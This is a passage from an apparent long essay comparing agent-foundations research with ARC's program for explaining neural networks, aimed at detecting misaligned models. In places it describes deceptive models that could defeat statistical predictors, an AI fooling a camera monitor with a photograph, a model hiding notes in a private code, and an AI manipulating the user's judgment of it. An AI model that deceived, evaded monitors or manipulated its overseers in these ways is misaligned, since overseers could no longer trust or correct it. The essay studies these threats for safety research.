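Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It goes through all the fast traders in order, caps what each can lose, and combines them into one trader, giving later ones less weight. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as long as orders change smoothly with prices.

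The result's main weakness is speed. No program can give, for every sentence and every threshold below $1, a day by which the sentence's price will have passed that threshold for good if the sentence is provable. With such a program, you could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking the prices after those days. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below some threshold, so one of the two searches would eventually succeed, but no program can decide provability for every sentence. You could also replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense and it would still meet the criterion, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about the first trillion days.

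Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm isn't meant for practical use. It can't concentrate on a question someone cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. They suggested using gradient descent to find roughly stable prices for a limited subject and a collection of very simple traders. They wrote that whether this would work was "an empirical question, and it remains to be tested."

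### Agents that reason about each other

When two AIXIs share a world, neither is in the set of environments that the other considers. The same thing happens with much simpler players. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and each assumes that the other makes the same move every time. The best strategy under that assumption is to watch one round and play the winning reply from then on. But a player who does this isn't making the same move every time, so both assumptions are false. Alice and Bob could widen their assumptions to include players who watch and reply, but the best strategy against that larger set may again fall outside it. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural set of strategies that includes the best strategy for learning to play against its members.

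One approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 more than half the time?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. Without this, a program could make the oracle wrong by querying it about itself and doing the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, the program always does. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and no answer is wrong.

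MIRI researchers used a reflective oracle to construct a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can include other agents like it. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approach the answers of at least one by running longer and revising its output. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls the AIXI construction an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. The paper's main criticism is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

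*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the idea to agents that are part of the universe they predict. Its hypotheses include universes containing agents that reason with the same set of hypotheses, and agents who start with different beliefs can share one oracle. The paper gives two constructions, one with a reflective oracle and one without, and claims that both solve the grain of truth problem for embedded agents. However, Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the general problem as still open despite the progress with reflective oracles. They want a set of strategies that is both general and natural, but nobody has defined "natural." The difference between the two papers may therefore be less about the mathematics than about what would count as a solution.

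### Hypotheses that leave things out

In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe, rather than a single distribution. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the real distribution. Suppose a Bayesian thinks a fair coin must land heads either one third or two thirds of the time. Both of those hypotheses are false. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis that the probability of heads is somewhere between one third and two thirds is true, and it leaves the exact probability open.

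To choose an action, the agent looks at the worst case its hypothesis allows. Suppose the left lever on a machine pays $5 on average, and the right lever pays an average of between $4 and $9, which an opponent can change every round. Someone who knew this would pull the left lever, because the right one might pay only $4. The standard for a learner is therefore $5 a round. Its regret after T rounds is

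regret = 5T − the total it can expect to have earned

If the opponent always sets the right lever to $9, a learner that stays on the left has no regret, although it has missed out on a lot of money.

The learner has to infer these ranges from what happens. Kosoy had already shown that, for a large class of such problems, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to about a constant times √T. If the number of rounds grows from 10,000 to a million, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall per round falls by a factor of ten. But that result didn't cover how long the learner would take to compute its moves.

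For a special case, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time and matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In that case, each lever and each outcome is a point in a ball, the reward is a linear function of both, and linear equations limit which average outcomes are possible for each lever. A further condition rules out cases where the solutions to those equations only just touch the edge of the ball.

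The method is easier to see in a simpler learner from the same paper, which keeps a region representing what it has learned about the equations. It pulls one lever for a block of rounds, then enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside it. For the next block, it chooses the lever whose worst case is best according to the region. Because the region starts small, untried levers look better than they are, so the learner explores. With blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds, its regret is also about T^(2/3). After a million rounds, that is 10,000 times a constant instead of 1,000 times.

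Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so no fast learner for them exists unless P equals NP. They call their work "a small step" toward the learners that alignment might need. The learner's actions also never change the levers in this problem, whereas most real actions change what happens next. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes problems in which actions do change the situation. In one family of these problems, a hypothesis makes a prediction about only one recommended action in each situation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims, as its title indicates, a worst-case advantage over standard methods.

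### What a capable agent must know

The theorem closest to existing AI systems assumes nothing about how an agent reasons. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that this knowledge can be recovered from its choices.

Their environment has finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between them never change. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the largest number of steps. The agent must achieve every such goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the method recovers an estimate of P whose error is at most

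√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the possible error is about 0.07. With goals a hundred times longer, it is about 0.007. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model of its world if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.01 and n = 101, the possible error is 0.015, larger than the probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about that event.

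The method offers the agent choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 percent of the time. With its first action, the agent must commit to making the door open either more than k times in 100 pushes or k times or fewer. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "k or fewer" when k is about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability it is acting on. An agent that cares only about the next step never faces a choice like this, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the environment from its behavior.

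They tested the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is evidence that the conclusion holds even when the assumptions fail, though the environment was tiny compared with anything a language model deals with. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) weakens the assumptions and also covers agents that are less general.

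Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help people supervise an AI that knows more about the world than they do, and cite ARC's 2021 report on this problem. That report's example of a diamond in a vault shows how much would remain to be done. The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but in the example, whether the diamond is there can be judged only through a camera. The theorem also assumes that the agent is good at the goals people give it, but people couldn't confirm that it was good at keeping the diamond in place without knowing whether the diamond was there. And the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain a model of the world, not how the agent uses it.

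### Concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural abstractions asks when one mind's concepts must also be present in another's. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Natural Latents*, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden quantities. Alice wants to be sure that she can work out her quantity, L, from Bob's, whatever his is. She needs two conditions:

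1. Mediation: once you know L, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
2. Redundancy: you can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A quantity that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium. You can find the temperature from either part, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one part from the details of the other.

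Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are both sufficient and necessary. Bob's quantity has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If each of them reveals L, then L is part of what they have in common, so Bob's quantity must reveal it too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden quantity, because each meets the first condition. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so each observation must reveal L by itself. The theorems also hold approximately, when X₁ and X₂ leave only a little uncertainty about L.

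Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both tosses land heads one third of the time, compared with a quarter if they were independent. The coin's bias explains this connection, but you can't work out the bias from one toss. No other quantity both explains the connection and can be worked out from either toss alone. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observations, which a human and an AI may not do.

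The evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite from trained networks is indirect. Researchers can find familiar concepts inside networks, and can sometimes join parts of different networks into a working system. This suggests that networks develop similar concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts are natural latents. To test that directly, researchers would have to find the quantity inside a network and measure how well it meets the two conditions.

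### Where the research happens now

*Logical Induction* had five authors, all at MIRI in 2016. MIRI has since turned to communication and policy, and the newer results come from several places. Richens and his coauthors work at Google DeepMind and presented their theorem at a major machine learning conference. Kosoy is at the Technion in Israel, and both Kosoy and Pathak are at CORAL, a small laboratory. Wentworth and Lorell list no institution. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* acknowledges funding from MIRI, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and two other organizations.

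Agent foundations researchers are harder to count now than when most of them worked at one institute. DeepMind's researchers present their theorem as a contribution to machine learning, though it is about agents in general. If such work counts as agent foundations, the field has more researchers, and closer ties to experiments, than its critics think.

### A common ancestor

A network's weights and input distribution mathematically determine its average output, so people are uncertain about it only because they can't do the whole calculation. ARC's problem is therefore a case of logical uncertainty, which logical induction also addresses.

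The two programs also share some history. Christiano wrote a technical report for MIRI in 2014, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, B is at least as likely as A. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Christiano's report as one of several proposals to relax this rule until someone has proved the implication, and add that this leaves open what probabilities to assign before then. They also thanked Christiano for comments, and his 2022 paper on heuristic arguments discusses logical induction as related work.

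The two programs are most alike in the conditions they place on a reasoner's expectations about its own later estimates. ARC's 2024 condition of iterated estimation was that an estimator shouldn't expect more arguments to move its estimate in a particular direction. A logical inductor has nearly the same property, since its price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to set later. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from their criterion, but only in the limit as the number of days goes to infinity, while ARC wanted its condition to hold for a program that runs once, in limited time.

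Natural latents have a similar connection with the presumption of independence. The mathematician Terence Tao, whose version of the rule ARC adopted, also gave a more advanced version, which treats two events with an obvious connection as independent once you know what causes the connection. This is Wentworth and Lorell's first condition for a natural latent, and ARC doesn't need their second. In the earlier example with three random bits, X was 1 when a and b were both 1, and Y was 1 when a and c were. The bit a fully explains why X and Y are correlated, so it belongs in ARC's explanation. But when X is 0, you can't tell what a is, so a fails the second condition and isn't a natural latent. So a good explanation in ARC's sense may contain nothing that a second mind would have to share.

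### Would a solution to one problem solve the other?

Researchers have had a logical inductor since 2016, but it doesn't do what ARC wants. Christiano and colleagues explain why in their 2022 paper. As with the argument about twin primes, a logical inductor gives weight to a kind of reasoning only after it has often predicted well. Its only input is a stream of facts such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true," rather than arguments, and its traders find patterns in those facts.

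A much faster logical inductor would have the same limitation. Suppose you used one to predict whether a model would misbehave on each of a long list of inputs, and the model behaved well on the first million. Some traders would bet that this would continue, and as they kept winning, the inductor would assign misbehavior a lower probability. This is a reasonable way to predict the digits of π, but a deceptive model would defeat it, and it breaks ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

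One of the traders might be an excellent heuristic estimator. The market's prices would then come to reflect its estimates, but nobody would know which trader it was or how it worked. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what such a network would have learned, not how to train one.

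In the other direction, suppose ARC finds an estimator with all the properties it wants. To turn the estimator into a logical inductor, you could give it every possible argument in order, one more each day, and use its estimates as prices. It respects proofs, so the price of any provable sentence would eventually reach $1.

But a trader might still exploit it. Suppose a function f returns 1 on every input, and none of the arguments so far gives any reason to expect this. The estimator puts the chance that f(n) = 1 at one half for each new n, however many earlier values it has checked. A trader can buy a share in f(n) = 1 every day for 50 cents and collect $1 as soon as someone computes f(n). The trader's profits grow without limit, so the estimator fails the logical induction criterion. The two programs conflict here because Garrabrant and colleagues require a reasoner to learn from a long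 run of ones, while ARC forbids this without a reason to expect the pattern.

The conflict disappears if some argument explains why f always returns 1. Once the list of arguments reaches it, the estimator raises its price to nearly $1 and the trader stops making money. Christiano and colleagues conjecture in an appendix that every true mathematical sentence has a deductive argument that makes it plausible. If they are right, both kinds of reasoner may reach much the same beliefs, given unlimited time. If they are wrong, some patterns have no explanation, and a logical inductor would eventually learn them while ARC's estimator never would.

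Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) gives another definition of a good estimate. For a fixed distribution of problems, an estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. An optimal estimator's errors can't be correlated with anything a fast program could compute, because correcting for the correlation would reduce them.

ARC tried a similar condition in 2024 and rejected it as a definition. Kosoy's definition doesn't restrict how a program gets its estimates, so the program could run a network on random inputs and report the average. ARC requires a mechanistic method, which rules this out.

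So a theory of logical uncertainty could be complete by one research program's standard and of little use to the other. It would also leave most of embedded agency unsolved. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 has to consider what would happen if it took the bill it won't take. A logical inductor's probability for that action falls to zero once the theorem prover has proved that the agent won't take it, and a heuristic estimator that respects proofs would also give it zero after seeing the proof. In both cases the agent divides zero by zero when it conditions on that action, as it did with ordinary probabilities.

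## Is the explanation problem easier only because it leaves out the hard part?

Someone can accept that explaining networks is more tractable and still think it is the wrong problem. On this view, ARC makes progress because it has set aside whatever makes alignment difficult, while work on a theory of agency at least addresses that difficulty, even if it is slow.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

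Hardly anyone has compared the two programs directly. In the papers described earlier, Demski and Kosoy make the case for their own problems without ranking them against ARC's. Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup if ordinary alignment methods break down, but he doesn't mention agent foundations when he surveys the alternatives in *Returning to ARC*. Wentworth has argued that MIRI's slow progress is only weak evidence that a theory of agency is difficult, because for most of its history MIRI didn't make a general theory its main target. He said that aiming at one directly had shown him how tractable it was, and he expected fairly fast progress, but he didn't compare his field with ARC's.

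Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), comes closest to a comparison. Soares, who works at MIRI, sorts more than a dozen research plans by whether they address one problem, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over rapidly to many new domains, but the alignment it got from training won't. His simplest version of the problem is to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and keeps doing so after it becomes very capable. Diamond is easy to define, and the AI doesn't have to accept correction, but he thinks people have basically no idea how to build such an AI.

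By this standard, Soares counts about three approaches that MIRI supported, including Kosoy's and Garrabrant's, as attempts to solve part of the problem. He adds natural abstractions and possibly a very ambitious form of interpretability (research on reading what goes on inside a network). He thinks nine or more others assume the problem away or try to get around it, including eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC's agenda at the time. Soares praises agent foundations for its choice of target, but he expected progress to be slow. At the last decade's pace, he thought such research would take a century to give people enough understanding of minds to align them, though early breakthroughs or having fifty researchers instead of three to six might shorten that. He therefore considers agent foundations more necessary than ARC's work, but nothing he says suggests that it is easier.

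In 2022, ARC planned to train a second system alongside an AI to report what the AI knew. Soares objected that an AI might gain abilities without gradient descent, as people did when knowledge began to accumulate in culture instead of genes, and that developers might then have no easy way to train away the resulting bad behavior. He also objected that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable, just as someone who had learned to decode an animal's visual cortex would be unable to interpret its thoughts if it started doing topology. If the reporting system did keep up, it would be a powerful AI itself, and someone would have to make sure it was honest.

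Soares wrote these objections as a dialogue with an imagined researcher and warned that he might have misunderstood the plan. A commenter familiar with ELK said he had misunderstood it. ELK was supposed to help define what to train a model for, and its designers never intended it to deal with a sharp left turn.

In a long reply, Christiano listed several ways an AI could become more capable without gradient descent, such as searching internally for plans that work or designing new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems, but none seemed fatal. An internal search, for instance, raises much the same difficulty as training, which ARC already had to deal with. An AI that was aligned before it redesigned its own thinking would at least try to stay aligned.

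Christiano's larger complaint was that Soares hadn't described what would be happening inside the AI during the sharp left turn, so Christiano couldn't apply ARC's approach to it. ARC's researchers describe a specific way that an AI's abilities could hold up far outside training, such as an accurate causal model of the world or longer chains of valid deduction. They then check whether a proposed alignment method would hold up too, and work on any gap they find. Christiano compared himself to a cryptographer who defends encrypted messages against one known attack while a skeptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

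Wentworth answered that this method assumes describing the problem faithfully isn't the hard part, and fails automatically if it is. Christiano said he wasn't asking for a formal description, only one specific enough to show how a particular approach goes wrong. He thought the best way to learn about a deep difficulty was to study its simplest instances, as people do in physics. The two sides agree on this more than they seem to, since Yudkowsky's cannonball, circling a perfectly round Earth, is also the simplest instance of something people don't understand. They disagree about which simple problem has the same difficulty as the real one.

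ARC's plan has changed since then, which weakens the second objection. ARC's explanations don't have to use concepts that people understand, and the program that writes them should record each piece of structure as training adds it. Soares also counted interpretability as a real attempt on the problem if it aimed high enough. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes ambitious interpretability as quite similar to ARC's agenda. By Soares's standard, ARC's plan may now be one of the few he approves of, although he doubted that such tools would keep working on a highly capable AI.

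The first objection still applies, because ARC's plan depends on watching training and an AI could also learn while people are using it. One commenter on the 2022 exchange described a language model that keeps notes, perhaps in a private code, and uses them to write better and better prompts for itself. It could become much more capable while its weights stayed fixed. An explanation of the weights would still be correct, but the notes would be part of the input. By Christiano's current account, a question that takes n bits to specify may need n more bits of advice, so something would have to keep producing advice as the notes grew. Readers of his 2026 announcement asked whether the agenda covers AIs that go on learning after deployment, or groups of AIs that interact over long periods.

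During the 2022 exchange, Christiano also said he thought Soares and Yudkowsky saw him as being specific about the parts of the problem that don't matter and pushing all the difficulty into the parts he leaves vague. This criticism is serious because ARC's best results concern averages of known functions over known distributions, and ARC has postponed most of the work that would connect them to a real AI. But every research plan postpones something, so the criticism holds only if learning to explain a network's own calculations would not make the postponed parts much easier.

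The post *steelmanning heuristic arguments* objects to the core of the program. Its author spent about three months at ARC and liked much of the detailed research, but left unconvinced by the agenda behind it. ARC wants a single language that combines statistical reasoning, such as the presumption of independence, with chains of logic. The author thinks these are entirely separate, and that examples like the twin primes only happen to involve both. The post calls ARC's position a motte-and-bailey, meaning a bold claim that is swapped for a modest one when challenged. ARC's methods for random networks are almost entirely statistical, so their success doesn't show that one language can combine both kinds of reasoning. The analyses of the smallest AlgZoo networks do combine case-checking with averages, but people wrote those by hand.

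### Facts that come from the data

If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it continues with "Obama." The full reason involves the 2008 election, the causes of that election, and so on. The network has learned only that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", not the history behind it. ARC calls a fact like this an empirical regularity and doesn't expect to explain it further.

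Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, thought the program was most likely to fail at deciding which facts an explanation may take as given. An explanation that took the model's good behavior as given would reveal nothing about deception. He had noticed that his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities, on which they were making little progress. He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

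The question doesn't arise for ARC's small test networks, because finding the second-largest number in a list is a mathematical task, and a network's accuracy at it follows from the weights and the definition of the task. Making every question mathematical in the same way would not remove the problem in the Barack Obama example. Suppose one network generates realistic inputs from random numbers, and another decides whether the model's response is catastrophic. The model's rate of catastrophic responses to these inputs is then a fact about three known networks. But the generator learned from real data, so explaining its output raises the same problem.

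Hilton at first hoped that ARC could reach something useful without settling the matter. After more thought, he agreed that Matolcsi was basically right. Any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data, so no realistic application can avoid the problem. Hilton still thought the problem looked no harder than explaining networks in the first place, and that it would become much more concrete once ARC had a working notion of an explanation.

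In 2026 Christiano proposed a clearer line between what must be explained and what can be assumed. When Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers expected to take some logical facts as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano says this was scary, because a method that doesn't have to explain the value of a queen might not have to explain why a model tells the truth. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from a computation, and to assume only facts about where the inputs come from. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the way the players choose their moves. So an estimator should be able to work out, for example, that losing its queen makes a model 96.2 percent less likely to beat a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than playing out a lot of games would.

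Of those facts, Christiano prefers the simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights. Niceness could in principle be a fact about the data too, if the data came from a process that drew inputs at random and threw away any on which model M would misbehave. But describing that process requires describing M. If this takes a trillion extra bits, a learner that gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−length), as AIXI does, would initially consider the filtered process 2^(10^12) times less likely than the unfiltered one.

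This deals with Matolcsi's example. A model's good behavior follows from its calculations, so ARC can't attribute it to the data. The answer is less complete for facts that are simple, true in training, and false later. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano acknowledges that what the method learns about the world has to generalize well. ARC's remedy for neural networks' unreliable generalization would therefore depend on learned models of the world that generalize reliably.

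Winer of ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from samples, as long as nobody learns about the model that way. He argues that gradient descent has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the outside world in that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

In his simplest example, each input x is a single number from a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. Let the spread be 1, and let f(x) be 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. You have 1,000 samples of x and want the average of f. You could run f on every sample and count the ones. Or you could use the samples only to estimate the average of x, and work out from the shape of the curve how often x exceeds 3. If the true average of x is 0, the right answer is 0.135 percent. Counting is typically off by about 0.116 percentage points, and the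 second method by about 0.014, roughly an eighth as much. But if x doesn't come from a bell curve, the second method may be badly wrong however many samples you have.

The same approach covers tools. When a model solves problems with a Python interpreter or a search engine, its success depends on things outside its weights. Matolcsi understood that ARC wanted to explain the model's real accuracy, not the model's own estimate of it. But ARC also held that an explanation only has to include as much information about the outside world as the model has learned, and he never understood how these two positions were compatible. Christiano's answer is to learn facts about the environment from data, such as that a calculator gives correct results, and to aim for roughly the facts the model has learned.

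ARC has spent very little time on any of this, although Winer thinks it has recently become a series of bounded technical questions. Christiano denies that postponing it is a trick. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in settings where every input is exactly defined. That is only his expectation, but the order of work seems reasonable, and of the postponed pieces, this one would benefit most from success on the core problem.

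### Explanations that refer to goals

Much of the outside world consists of people and organizations with goals, and people use those goals to explain what happens in it. Matolcsi expects to find food in a store because the store employs fairly competent people whose job is to stock the shelves. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it, and he sees no other concise way to explain why it is there. If an AI works with people or other AIs, a formal explanation of its success may need to include explanations of this kind, which ARC's researchers called teleological.

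Such steps are dangerous in the example of the diamond in the vault. Suppose the only explanation for the camera's picture of a diamond is that the AI guarding the vault wants the camera to show one and is good at getting what it wants. That explanation works just as well if the AI has put a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. Matolcsi never learned how much of an explanation could take this form.

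If ARC needed these steps, it might also need an account of what it means for a system to have a goal and pursue it competently, which agent foundations researchers are trying to provide. ARC's current plan avoids needing such an account for the model itself. In Christiano's chess example, the estimator only has to give a lower chance of winning to a model that isn't trying to win, without detecting that it isn't trying. The same applies to an opponent that is also a network. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano notes that predicting the result of a game between two AIs requires understanding both.

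People are a harder case, because nobody has the equivalent of their weights. ARC would have to treat human behavior as part of the environment and learn about it from data. This doesn't require a definition of a goal, and language models already predict what people write without one. But it assumes people will keep behaving as they did in the data. Explaining someone's behavior by their goals is useful because it also predicts what they will do when circumstances change. A theory of agency might therefore improve ARC's estimates in unfamiliar situations, though ARC could make estimates without one.

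The more serious gap is that Christiano's method wouldn't guarantee that an AI built by an aligned AI was aligned too. Christiano accepts this and says his agenda doesn't promise safety for all future systems. ARC would help automated researchers as it tries to help human ones, by giving them better alignment techniques. Christiano expects an aligned AI to recognize the problem and work on it, as future people would.

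Agent foundations researchers consider this one of the central problems, and ARC does leave it out. ARC's choice makes sense if the first very capable AIs are aligned and have time to solve the problem before they build anything more capable. If they don't have that time, or their developers push them ahead anyway, someone will need to have solved it earlier.

### Good results for the wrong reasons

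People who see a diamond on the camera want to know whether the picture looks normal for the usual reason. ARC's name for a method that could tell them is mechanistic anomaly detection. It would work roughly like this:

1. During training, find an explanation of why the camera shows a diamond. For example, the diamond is on its stand, it reflects light, and the lens focuses the light.
2. When the camera shows a diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
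3. If it doesn't, raise an alarm, even though the picture looks normal.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wrote that a heuristic estimator might let people see "why" a model makes its predictions, but they cautioned that this wouldn't be straightforward.

One difficulty is defining "the same explanation." A photograph in front of the lens is a new reason for the picture, but so is a replacement camera, a brighter lamp, or a guard who has moved the diamond to another stand. If the method raises an alarm for all of these, people will learn to ignore it. But if it allows small departures from the usual explanation, a clever thief may exploit one. Hilton listed false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

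Winer of ARC reports that nobody has stated the idea as an exact conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly postponed work on it. His outline of ARC's plan lists it as optional.

The hard part can be left out only for some kinds of catastrophe. If a detector can recognize the catastrophe from a model's output, ARC can estimate how often the detector will fire without considering the reasons behind the output. But if, for example, a diamond is gone and a photograph showing it in place is good enough to fool the detector, even an accurate estimate of how often the detector fires will give false reassurance. ARC began with this problem in 2021.

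Christiano plans to approach it in stages. ARC is now explaining computations, in which every quantity has an exact definition. It would next explain things that people can observe, and finally things like the diamond itself, which he would define as whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations. He has ideas about why this should work, but in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* he calls them "far from a complete story."

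Explaining networks would probably help, since comparing explanations requires having them first. But it wouldn't show which differences between explanations matter. The criticism that ARC has postponed the hard part fits this piece of the problem better than any other.

### What a model should be aligned to

ARC's plan also needs a target. Winer describes it as a mathematically exact function, possibly slow and impractical, that scores how good a model's outputs are, or perhaps how good the resulting state of the world is.

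A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that no explanation of a model could show whether it is aligned, because that depends on who is asking, what they meant, what they didn't know, and what happens afterward, none of which is in the weights. For example, suppose two people tell the same model to delete an old folder, and it does. One has a backup and needs the space. The other has forgotten that the folder contains the only copy of her thesis. The weights, the instruction and the response are the same in both cases, but only the first person got what they wanted.

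The commenter is right about this, but ARC isn't looking for the target in the weights. Its plan treats the score as separate, and an explanation only has to help estimate how well a model will score. The commenter also agreed that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a model accessed data it shouldn't have or did something irreversible without asking. The remaining objection is that properties narrow enough to specify leave out most of what people mean by alignment.

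Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He says the best current plans combine corrigibility, in which the AI defers to its user's future self, with indirect normativity, in which it defers to its own guess about what an idealized version of the user would want. He prefers a modest form of indirect normativity. The AI would keep the user safe, help her learn about the world, and leave the hard questions for her to answer later.

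Even in this modest version, an AI scored by the user's later judgment could do well by influencing that judgment instead of improving her life. This is much like the diamond problem, with the user's opinion in place of the camera. Winer suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model toward either idea, but says nobody will be able to test this for years. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the rest of the field well enough to work on it.

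Soares's preferred research doesn't supply a target either. He has written elsewhere that working out how to aim an AI at all looks harder to him than working out where to aim it, and his diamond example deliberately sets aside the second question. So critics who think the hard part for ARC is choosing the target can't count on his support. Kosoy's agenda is an exception, since one of its goals is to specify what it means for an AI and a human to be aligned.

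### What explanations would be worth without the full plan

Hilton thinks the best case for ARC's research is its more limited goal of building a formal framework that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. He thinks such a framework would quite likely be useful for something, just as a complete account of how networks work would be. He treats detecting anomalies and estimating rare catastrophes as ways to test the framework and refine the plans, and is prepared to revise both.

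Matolcsi asked Hilton for an example of such a framework that ignored empirical regularities and still had many uses. Hilton discussed this with others and came up with only one, estimating the chance of a catastrophe when both the inputs and the catastrophe are formally defined. They didn't find it especially compelling. He also worried that the estimates would be too noisy to detect small probabilities. An estimate that may be off by one in a million can't distinguish a risk of one in a billion from no risk at all.

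Hilton's case is plausible but not very specific. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes the stronger claim that the incomprehensibility of neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem. Because nobody understands why a network works, nobody can tell which changes in its inputs will make it stop working, or see from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. If he is right, explaining networks is the hard part, or much of it. Even Soares wants much more work on understanding networks, though he expects it mainly to strengthen some other plan.

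### The same test for agent foundations

Suppose agent foundations researchers finish their work, with exact definitions of an agent, a goal and alignment, and proofs of what follows from them. A developer then gives them a network with a trillion weights and asks whether it is safe.

The existing theorems about agents wouldn't help much. Whether a system is a logical inductor depends on its behavior over infinitely many days, so no finite record of a network's answers could show whether the network is one. The Löbian obstacle concerns agents that act only on proofs. The theorem by Richens and colleagues does apply to any sufficiently capable agent, but it covers only what the agent knows about its environment and leaves open what the agent will do with that knowledge.

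One critic of the field complains that success in Kosoy's, Wentworth's or Altair's work would look the same whether or not today's AIs were language models trained with reinforcement learning, which the critic thinks almost certainly makes the work useless in practice. Someone else replied that natural abstractions, at least, includes claims that researchers can check on today's networks. Garrabrant has said that, as far as he remembers, *Embedded Agency* didn't mention AI before editing, and that agent foundations papers have always tended to sound more focused on AI than the ideas behind them were.

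Researchers often justify such work by saying that "we are confused about agency." *We are confused about agency* asks who "we" are. If "we" means humanity, some individuals or professions may already understand what most people don't, and the remedy would be education and communication, which MIRI has now taken up. If "we" means the researchers, a finished theory would end their confusion but might not help the developer with the network.

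Defenders can reply that a theory tied to today's networks would become obsolete when people started building AI differently. Wentworth applies the same standard to ambitious interpretability. He wants tools that keep working when the architecture, the training method or the AI's own concepts change, and that reliably connect structures in a network to things people understand, such as a search process or a model of the world. He hopes for theorems showing that certain structures will appear in a wide range of systems, so that researchers would know what to look for. In 2022 he said he was spending most of his time on how such systems represent abstractions, which looked to him like a much more ambitious version of interpretability.

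Knowing what to look for would be valuable, but someone would still have to find it. Suppose the theory supplies a test A(x, y), which returns 1 when response y to situation x shows that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. To apply it to a network f with weights w, the developer needs to know

the average of A(x, f(x; w)) over all the situations x that might arise

This includes rare situations and ones that nobody can stage, where sampling fails for the same reasons that led ARC to look for mechanistic estimates. If the test concerns a network's internal structure instead of its responses, someone has to find that structure among a trillion weights, and nobody has shown that this is feasible.

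So a finished theory of agency would leave much of ARC's problem unsolved for any network trained by gradient descent. It might, however, give ARC an exact statement of what to estimate, which ARC now lacks. People could do without ARC's methods only if they used the theory to design an AI whose safety followed from how it was built. That was the original hope for agent foundations, but such an AI would have to compete with networks trained in the usual way.
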